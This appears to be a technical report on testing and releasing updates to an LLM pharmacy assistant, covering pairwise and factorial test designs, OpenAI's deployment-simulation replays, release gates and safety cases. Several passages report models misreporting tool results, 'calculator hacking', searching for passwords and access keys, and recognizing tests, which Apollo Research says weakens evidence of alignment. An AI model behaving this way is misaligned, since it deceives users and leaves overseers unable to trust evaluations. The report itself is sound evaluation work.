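| 00111 | Index–tools, index–guardrail, tools–guardrail |
| 10011 | Base model–tools, base model–guardrail, tools–guardrail |
| 11001 | Base model–prompt, base model–guardrail, prompt–guardrail |
| 11100 | Base model–prompt, base model–index, prompt–index |

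All ten pairs of new versions appear in the right-hand column, and 00000 covers all ten pairs of old ones. The other 20 combinations pair the new version of one component with the old version of another. These are all covered too, because each component is new in exactly three runs and no two components are new in the same three runs. Each component is therefore new in at least one run where any given other component is old.

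*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. By the formula it uses, six runs is the minimum needed to cover every pair of versions when there are five to ten components with two versions each. Covering every pair therefore takes no more runs here than changing one component at a time.

These six runs do not include 11111, the configuration the pharmacy intends to release, so it should add that as a seventh. A team that includes the release configuration from the start can cover all 40 combinations in six runs, using 00000, 11111, 11100, 10011, 01010 and 00101. But seven runs are probably better, because in that six-run list the new prompt and the new guardrail appear together only in 11111, which makes a fault in that pair harder to trace.

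Some pairs of versions can't occur together. For example, if the new prompt refers to a tool found only in the new tool set, the pharmacy will never release the new prompt with the old tools. Deleting the two runs that combine them, 11001 and 11100, would also remove the only tests of several other pairs. Replacing those two runs with 11011, 11110 and 10101 covers the 39 remaining pairs in seven runs, or eight with the release.

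Finding the shortest list of tests is computationally hard in general once some pairs are forbidden, but a computer can still search for it when there are only five components. For larger systems, common tools build a list step by step. *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that two of these tools used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of pairs. The paper's method accepts forbidden combinations and required ones, such as an intended release.

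Covering every pair of versions may not be enough. The pharmacy's versions form 80 three-way combinations, and the seven runs cover 60 of them. Ten runs can cover all 80: five with exactly one new version and five with exactly one old version. For any three components, the first five runs cover the combinations with none or one of them new, and the other five cover those with two or all three new.

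### How many conditions trigger a fault

The case for testing pairs depends on how many settings must coincide to cause a failure. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in ordinary software by reading fault reports and counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

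*An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) examined the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added a scientific data system at NASA and reviewed earlier results on recalled medical devices. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the percentages for the NASA system.

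| Software | Reports | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 28.6% | 76.1% | 95.0% |
| Apache server | 171 | 41.7% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Medical devices | 109 | 66% | 97% | 99% |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and the most complex medical one needed four. If the pharmacy's faults followed the same pattern, pairwise testing would find most of them but miss a substantial minority. According to NIST's guide, pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more and is not sufficient for critical systems.

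The percentages are less certain than they look. Only 109 of 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to classify. Kuhn and Reilly point out that testers may have found the easy faults first, which would make the counts of conditions too low. Apache reports often listed configuration settings as the conditions, and some may have been irrelevant, which would make the counts too high.

Their paper also covers a system closer to the pharmacy's, the software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing individual values and pairs detected 88% of the software's correctness and convergence faults but only 50% of the faults in the interface to its engine. Faults between components may therefore be harder to find this way than faults within one.

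A newer study supports the general approach. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects", but several studies found that covering four to six conditions detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

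### Why the guarantee is weaker for language models

Two component versions that cause failures together in a language model may do so only occasionally, whereas a fault triggered by two settings in an ordinary program usually appears whenever a test combines them. Suppose the new prompt and the new guardrail together cause dangerous answers to 2% of questions about warfarin. If the suite contains 50 such questions, one pass with both components has a 36% chance of missing the fault.

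Repeated trials reduce this risk but multiply the cost:

| Test plan | One pass | Five passes | Trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 configurations | $280 | $1,400 | 20,965 |
| All 32 configurations | $1,280 | $6,400 | 95,840 |

The last column multiplies the 2,995 failure-free trials that one configuration needs.

Research teams face the same problem. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* used 72 system prompts with each model. It tested ten open models on 850 safety requests each, but cost limited it to 28 to 30 requests for the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few requests, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by more than three percentage points.

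Failures also depend on what the customer writes. NIST's guide distinguishes combinations of configuration settings from combinations of inputs, and the pharmacy needs to test both. It could vary the painkiller (four options), the blood thinner (three), the language (two) and whether the customer names her medicine or only describes it (two). That makes 48 kinds of question, but 12 can cover every pair of options. Asking those 12 in each of seven configurations takes 84 trials per pass, compared with 1,536 for all 48 in every possible configuration.

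The NIST percentages may not apply to language models. Ordinary programs contain explicit branches. In the guide's example of a two-way fault, the code fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A language model has no such list of conditions, and many parts of a long conversation can influence its answer together, so its faults might require more conditions than those in Mozilla or Apache.

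*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that tests of small combinations can help predict the results of larger ones. The researchers altered the inputs to image and text classifiers, for example by blurring a picture and changing its brightness, and measured the share of correct answers. If two changes act independently, and the model keeps 90% of its correct answers under one and 80% under the other, it should keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under both. A different result indicates that the changes interact. The researchers trained a second model on tests with one or two changes, and it predicted overall accuracy under three or four changes with an error below 7%.

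This is encouraging because the method treats outcomes as rates. But an average error of a few percentage points is far too large when dangerous answers are rare. The experiments also changed inputs rather than component versions. *FairSense* (2025) applies covering arrays to the configurations of machine-learning systems, but uses them to choose simulations of long-term fairness.

### Finding the responsible component or pair

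A covering array can show that something is wrong without showing which component caused it. The table gives invented results for 200 questions about warfarin in each run.

| Run | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| 00000 | 2 |
| 01110 | 3 |
| 00111 | 2 |
| 10011 | 1 |
| 11001 | 19 |
| 11100 | 2 |
| 11111 | 17 |

The two bad runs share the new base model, the new prompt and the new guardrail. Run 11100 combined the new base model with the new prompt, and run 10011 combined it with the new guardrail. Both gave few dangerous answers, so neither pair is enough to cause the problem, and nor is any of the three components alone. If there is a single cause, it must be the new prompt with the new guardrail, or all three together. One extra run, 01001, would distinguish between these explanations because it has the new prompt and guardrail but the old base model.

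Such a fault could arise from two reasonable decisions. Suppose the product team removes the prompt's instruction about combining medicines because the guardrail stops unsafe replies, and the safety team removes the guardrail's check for unsafe combinations because the prompt handles them. Each update passes when tested with the old version of the other component, so tests that change one component at a time would miss the fault.

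Comparing averages would be misleading here. In the first six runs, configurations with the new base model average 7.3 dangerous answers and those with the old one average 2.3. The averages for the new and old guardrails are the same, so the two changes look equally responsible. The new tools appear to prevent dangerous answers because the one bad run happened not to include them. These effects are confounded, meaning that the results from this design cannot separate them.

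A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of the suspected components. With the other three components at their new versions, the prompt and the guardrail need four runs:

| | Old guardrail | New guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2 | 2 |
| New prompt | 3 | 17 |

Let Y₁₀ be the number of dangerous answers with the new prompt and the old guardrail, and label the other results the same way. The main effect of the prompt is its average effect across both guardrails:

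[(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)] / 2 = (1 + 15) / 2 = 8

The interaction is the difference between those two effects:

(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = 15 − 1 = 14

The new prompt adds one dangerous answer with the old guardrail and 15 with the new one, so the main effect of 8 describes neither case well. A team that reports only main effects would miss the reason for the failure.

If any of the five components could be responsible, a full factorial takes 32 runs. The 16 runs with an odd number of new versions are enough to separate every main effect and pairwise interaction from one another. They also include 11111, where all five versions are new. However, each pairwise interaction is confounded with the interaction of the other three components, which is a reasonable risk if three-way interactions are rare.

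When a release has already failed, selective reversion takes fewer runs. The team starts from 11111 and restores one old version at a time, for a total of five runs. In this example, restoring either the old prompt or the old guardrail would remove most of the dangerous answers, while the other three reversions would change little. When two reversions each fix the problem, the fault occurs only when both new versions are present. A team that stopped after the first successful reversion would blame only one of them.

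If no single reversion helps, the team has to revert components in pairs, as in the example with two harmful lines in Grok's prompt.

The timing of tests can also confound results. If the pharmacy tests all the old prompts on Monday and all the new ones on Tuesday, a silent update on Monday night will look like an effect of the prompt. Running the configurations in random order, with a frozen index and the same grader, makes this mistake less likely.

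### Experiments on AI systems

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) shows how a factorial design can resolve confounding. Its main experiment on a security task had changed the system prompt and the user's prompt together. The researchers then varied them separately on two Gemini models and measured recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches. The results for Gemini 3 Flash were:

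| | Neutral user prompt | Security-focused user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-focused system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The security-focused user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points when paired with the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points when paired with the security-focused system prompt. Averaged across the two system prompts, its main effect was 0.9 points, while the interaction was −27.4 points. Each security-focused prompt raised recall on its own, but using both produced lower recall than using the security-focused system prompt alone. Recall does not measure false alarms, so these figures do not show which configuration was best overall.

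*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* provides the closest evidence on version updates. It tested successive models with two fixed methods of grading search results. One asks the model directly for a grade, and the other has it check whether a passage answers a list of questions. The table shows how often the grades exactly matched human assessors' grades on one of the two test collections.

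| Update | Direct grading | Grading by questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.80% → 35.63% | 38.95% → 45.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → Qwen 3 8B | 58.12% → 42.76% | 47.87% → 15.15% |
| Qwen 3 8B → Qwen 3.5 9B | 42.76% → 36.09% | 15.15% → 56.43% |

The update to GPT-5 Mini lowered agreement by 20.2 points with one prompt and raised it by 6.1 with the other, an interaction of 26.3 points. On the second collection, the changes were −21.6 and +1.0 points. In the toxicity tests by Ma and colleagues, an update also helped one prompt and hurt another. But the two prompts here are different grading methods, not an old and a new version of one prompt.

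*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) compares all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On 400 theorems, access to a specialized translation model raised the share of faithful translations by 3.9 percentage points when the agent had no feedback from Lean, and lowered it by 2.0 points when it did. The average effect was 0.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

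In this design, Zhang and colleagues used the result of a single direct request to the model, rather than a run of the agent, for the configuration with no tools. Comparisons with that configuration therefore confound the effect of adding a tool with the effect of letting the model work in several steps.

The most complete experiment, in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), tested all 32 subsets of five agent components: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-review. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a statistical model with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding terms for every pair of components worsened predictions for held-out configurations.

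This evidence that interactions matter little is weaker than it seems, because the tool component accounted for most of the differences and was confounded. It included the command for submitting an answer, so configurations without tools lacked the normal way to finish the task. Part of the apparent benefit of tools may come from that command.

Liu also found signs that a component's effect depends on the base model. Adding self-review to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repetitions. The same change raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.369 to 0.441, but only in a single run. Single-run scores were unreliable here too. The combination of planning, tools, reasoning and self-review scored 0.254 in the first run, third best of all 32 subsets, but averaged 0.170 over ten runs, the lowest of the 11 configurations listed.

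There is little evidence for using these designs on AI products. None of these experiments tests combinations of old and new versions of a base model, prompt, index, tool set and guardrail, and most measure accuracy rather than safety. They show that interactions can be large, but not how common they are or how often testing pairs would find them.

The low price of the seven-run design is a better reason for the pharmacy to use it than the NIST percentages are. Running it with five passes for each of the two base model updates would cost about $2,800 a year. For the other 433 updates, the pharmacy can compare the current configuration with the next one, and add the rollback target when that differs from a configuration it has already approved.

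## Continuous evaluation before and after release

Testing the right configurations reveals little if the test questions differ from what customers ask. One remedy is to replay real conversations through the new model, as OpenAI now does before some releases. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this method, called Deployment Simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

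Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions and measure how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. This rate is the forecast.
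5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

Suppose a customer told the pharmacy's assistant last month that she takes warfarin, discussed a delivery and then asked about ibuprofen. The replay keeps that whole exchange, and the candidate model generates only the reply to the ibuprofen question. Real conversations contain digressions and half-explained questions that people rarely think to write into a regression suite.

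OpenAI tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate and help with violence, and the other nine include inventing facts and misreporting what a tool returned. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026, to forecast three updates: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for the first two long after those releases. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts after the release but before looking at the real results.

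### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after an update. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 (54%). The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. With only 13 cases, the simulation's true accuracy could be as low as 64%, even if the cases were independent. Across all 20 behaviors, its accuracy on changes of this size was 84%.

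The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much worse. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the behaviors.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
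| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method, because anyone who expected the old rate to continue would have missed a threefold increase. The fourth row shows a serious failure, because the forecast did not predict that the rate of encouraging emotional reliance would rise to 2.5 times its old level.

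Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors. It did better on behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for eight of the 11 in that group. But a team doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

OpenAI also presents calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared with GPT-5.1, as a success for the method. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. When the researchers later simulated the GPT-5.1 release, their automated search found the fault, so the method would have revealed it before users encountered it. But this is only one fairly common fault, and the team already knew about it when they ran the simulation. The forecast for calculator hacking also had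 the largest error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, at 21 times too low.

### What to hold fixed in a replay

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the real rate after release. Then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

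The first factor on the right measures the effect of using an older model's conversations. The second measures the difference between the simulation and the live product, because the model is the same in both. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the mismatch between the simulation and the live product was software that generated replies differently, which they have since fixed.

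The pharmacy therefore needs to replay conversations through its whole application. For a new base model, it should set up the other parts as follows:

| Part | Setup for both models | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text planned for release | An effect of the prompt looks like an effect of the model |
| Retrieval index | One frozen snapshot, searched again for each reply | One model sees newer leaflets, or gets passages that suit the other model's search terms |
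| Tools | The definitions planned for release, with recorded or simulated results | The candidate changes real orders |
| Guardrail model | The planned version and threshold, with replies graded before and after screening | The guardrail hides a worse base model |
| Settings | The temperature and reasoning effort planned for release | The replay tests a configuration that no customer will use |

The pharmacy should run the old model through the same replay, so that a flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally has less effect on the comparison. To test a new prompt or guardrail, the pharmacy can keep the base model fixed and change only that part. If any part changes between the forecast and the release, the forecast no longer describes the system customers will get.

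Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a new model may make calls that the old one never made. In a test on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, another language model simulated the tool results. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a task from the simulated one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

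OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer use of the method, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for one type of misbehavior, searching for passwords and access keys.

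### What a replay can miss

A replay can reveal only faults that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, but a new kind of fault has to be more common than that for a search to find it reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If a fault appears 20 times on average in samples of a given size, only about 0.5% of those samples will contain fewer than ten cases. In 700,000 conversations, 20 cases correspond to a rate of about one in 35,000. By the same standard, if the pharmacy replays a month's 10,000 questions about medicines, it can reliably find only new kinds of fault that occur at least once in 500 questions, so it still needs written tests for rare dangers.

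The method also tests only the next reply. Suppose the old model asked a customer which painkillers she had taken, and she mentioned ibuprofen. A new model that never asks this question would still see her answer in the replay and might give safe advice because of it. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the pharmacy should still test the new model on such conversations from the first message.

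Customers may also behave differently after the release. If the new assistant can read photographs, people will send pictures of pill packets, which no old conversation contains. Even without a new model, rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT typically varied more from week to week than from one version to the next. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation.

Privacy limits the sample too. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details. It left out temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts may not apply to them. The pharmacy's customers who refuse consent may be the ones with the most sensitive questions. A team with no conversations of its own could start with a public collection, though the forecasts would be less accurate. Forecasts based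 on WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

### Contracts and release gates

Chishti and Oyinloye propose deciding whether to release an update using production contracts, which state the behavior an application requires; a regression suite grouped by risk; and gates, which stop an update if any group falls short of its contract, even if other groups score highly. In their example of a coding assistant, code that uses a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and no code may violate a security rule.

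The pharmacy's gates could look like this:

| Group | Contract | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Combining medicines | Refer the customer to a pharmacist | No confirmed new failure, and an upper limit of 0.5 points on the rise in the failure rate |
| Emergencies | Give the emergency number at once | No failure in five passes |
| Orders | Change an order only after the customer agrees | No unauthorized tool call |
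| Shop information | Give current hours and stock | At most 2 points worse |

The pharmacy has to set these limits before it sees any results. Otherwise it can let good ratings outweigh a warning, as OpenAI did when it launched its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Chishti and Oyinloye tested the idea in a small trial. They wrote 25 prompts on three programming topics, entered them by hand into the web versions of seven Claude models three to five times each, and checked the results partly by eye. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between models, while tasks with structured output often broke. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a safety check the next day. The researchers suspect a silent update, but with so few runs, random variation could explain it. The trial shows that a team can write such contracts and find failures with them, but not how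 often the gates would give the correct result.

They also chose their thresholds by intuition, which they identify as an open problem. If a gate requires at least 95 passes in 100 cases, a system with a true pass rate of 97% would fail it 8% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 93% would pass it 29% of the time. A larger suite reduces both error rates.

### From a change to a full release

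Each type of change calls for different tests before release.

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Base model | The whole suite in the seven configurations, a replay of recent conversations, and the guardrail on the new model's replies |
| System prompt | The whole suite, with the complete instructions that the application will send |
| Documents in the index | A comparison of the passages found, new answers where these differ, and harmful requests that the new documents could help answer |
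| Splitting, ranking or embedding model | The passage check and the whole suite |
| Tool set | Definitions, permissions and recorded requests, then the whole suite with every tool call logged |
| Guardrail model | Labeled replies from the current base model, then the whole suite with blocks and reroutes counted |
| Application code | A comparison of the requests sent to the model, including after a long pause, then the whole suite |

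A silent update triggers none of these tests, so the pharmacy also runs the suite every month and after any alarm from its endpoint detector.

An important update that passes then goes through a shadow run. The application sends a copy of each live message to the new configuration and stores the reply without showing it to the customer. The new configuration can look up prescriptions, but stand-ins replace the tools that change orders. A shadow run uses current documents, stock and servers, which avoids much of the simulation error that OpenAI found. Like a replay, it tests only the next reply, because the customer responds to what the old version wrote. Pharmacists can grade every case where the two versions take different actions, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample is useful because both versions may answer a question about a dose, but only one may get it right.

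A staged rollout then gives the new version to a small share of customers and widens it if the results stay acceptable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in phases, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. Such a rollout is a poor way to discover rare dangers. Suppose the new version gives a dangerous answer to one in 200 questions about medicines, and customers ask 2,300 such questions a week:

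| Stage | Questions to the new version per week | Dangerous answers that reach customers per week | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 2,300 | 0 | 2 days |
| 5% of customers | 115 | 0.6 | 5 weeks |
| 25% of customers | 575 | 2.9 | 1 week |
| Everyone | 2,300 | 11.5 | 2 days |

The shadow run finds this fault as quickly as a full release would, without harming anyone, as long as someone grades the replies. The rollout is more useful for effects that depend on how customers respond, such as an assistant that gives in after a customer insists three times. The rollout also provides a better comparison than last month's figures because both groups of customers use the assistant in the same week, so a flu outbreak or an advertising campaign affects them equally.

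Monitoring continues after the full release. The pharmacy can count referrals, refusals, blocks and tool calls automatically, and have pharmacists grade a random sample of answers about medicines. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agent safety, recommends also measuring an agent's behavior during a task, such as how often it violates a constraint. The survey lists versioned logs, with personal details omitted where necessary, and a way to roll back changes among the basic parts of such a system.

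The team should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback and who can order one at night. For example, one confirmed case of the assistant approving ibuprofen for a customer on warfarin could be enough for the team to send all medicine questions to a pharmacist while it investigates. The team has to roll back to a configuration that passes the current suite. Rolling back does not undo what the assistant has already done, so the team also has to use the logs to find canceled deliveries and contact customers who received bad advice.

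Each confirmed incident then becomes a test case. The team removes personal details, writes down the required behavior and adds variations, such as another blood thinner or a customer who never names her medicine. It also adds a similar but harmless question to check that the repair doesn't make the assistant refuse too much. Running the new cases on earlier configurations shows whether the incident was a regression or an old fault.

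### When the tests themselves change

Adding test cases taken from failures biases comparisons in favor of the new version. Suppose each of 1,000 cases has a 10% chance of failing on any run. In one run, about 100 cases fail, and the team puts them in a new suite. If the team reran the same version on that suite, only about 10 would fail. An equally good new version would therefore appear to have fixed 90 faults. To avoid this, the team should rerun the old version on the new cases before comparing the two versions. It also has to keep cases that the old version passes, because only those can become regressions.

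OpenAI's hardest safety tests have a related problem. They use cases that existing models handle badly, so a new model can more easily look better by comparison. For the tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which helps check whether Astra learned more than its training examples. The pharmacy can similarly hide some cases from the people who edit the prompt.

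Other cases become too easy to measure progress. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) because recent models passed nearly every case. Easy cases can still detect a regression, and OpenAI retests new models on jailbreaks it found in the past. The pharmacy should therefore keep a sample of its easy cases and remove a case only when the requirement behind it has changed. For example, if a new leaflet lowers a maximum dose, a case graded against the old figure would mark the correct answer wrong.

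Models can also recognize tests and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled about 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often recognized the tests by the format of their questions.

This matters for comparisons between versions because a newer model may recognize tests more often. In the replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, so part of Astra's improvement could come from recognizing the simulation. After excluding every task where either model showed this awareness, OpenAI still counted 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. That is reassuring, but it covers only awareness that the models put into words. In separate tests by Apollo Research, which studies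 deception by AI models, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The pharmacy can reduce signs of a test by using real wording and the full production prompt, and by giving its test accounts ordinary names instead of "Test Customer 1".

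OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its graders, policies and data change. Before switching graders, the pharmacy should grade saved replies from both versions with both graders. These are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Replies graded as unsafe | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 50 |
| New version | 22 | 51 |

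A team that compared the old version's original score with the new version's latest one would see a rise from 20 to 51, but scoring both versions with the same grader shows almost no difference, whichever grader is used. Pharmacists then have to check the replies on which the graders disagree, because the new grader may be stricter, wrong, or better at detecting real faults.

The rest of the evaluation can contain errors too. After seeing the real GPT-5.4 results, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in how they had calculated forecasts from the difficult prompts. Correcting it raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage from 0.006 to 0.047. OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test incorrectly. Teams should treat the evaluation software as another component, with its own version number and tests.

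### Reopening the safety case

Passing individual tests doesn't establish that the whole assistant is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument for that conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts, shown here for the pharmacy:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Fewer than one in 1,000 questions about combining medicines gets a dangerous answer |
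| Argument | The base model refers most of these questions, and the guardrail stops most of the dangerous replies that remain |
| Evidence | 2,995 trials without a failure, guardrail results on labeled replies, and pharmacists' reviews of live answers |
| Scope | The listed component versions, adult customers, and written questions in English |

In aviation, engineers can certify software and then freeze it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach doesn't work when a vendor controls the model, because an update can invalidate old evidence without the system's owner knowing. They recommend tracing each claim to its evidence across versions and renewing both as the system changes.

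After a change, the pharmacy can reopen its case in five steps:

1. Compare the new configuration with the one in the scope and list the differences.
2. Mark all evidence that involved a changed component as out of date.
3. Find every claim that depends on this evidence, including claims about components that haven't changed.
4. Run the missing tests and check whether the argument still holds.
5. Approve the revised case with its new scope, or restrict the assistant until the evidence is sufficient.

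The third step is easy to get wrong. A new base model obviously affects the claim that the model refers most questions, but it also affects the claim about the guardrail, because the evidence for that claim came from the old model's replies.

The pharmacy can't hold a full review after each of its 435 updates a year. It can write routine changes into the scope, for example by allowing the nightly index update if the passage check and the affected test cases pass. A new base model, a tool that can change orders, or a confirmed dangerous answer would still require a full review.

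Safety cases of this kind are not yet established practice at AI companies. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes them as a goal it is working toward and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The paper's guidelines cover training runs, not product updates. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to deployed models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework requires updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and a review at least once a year.

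The word "materially" would be hard for a deployer to apply, because a change of a few words can look minor until someone tests it. A change in any listed version is a clearer trigger. A confirmed silent update also takes the assistant outside its approved scope, even if the vendor keeps the same model name.
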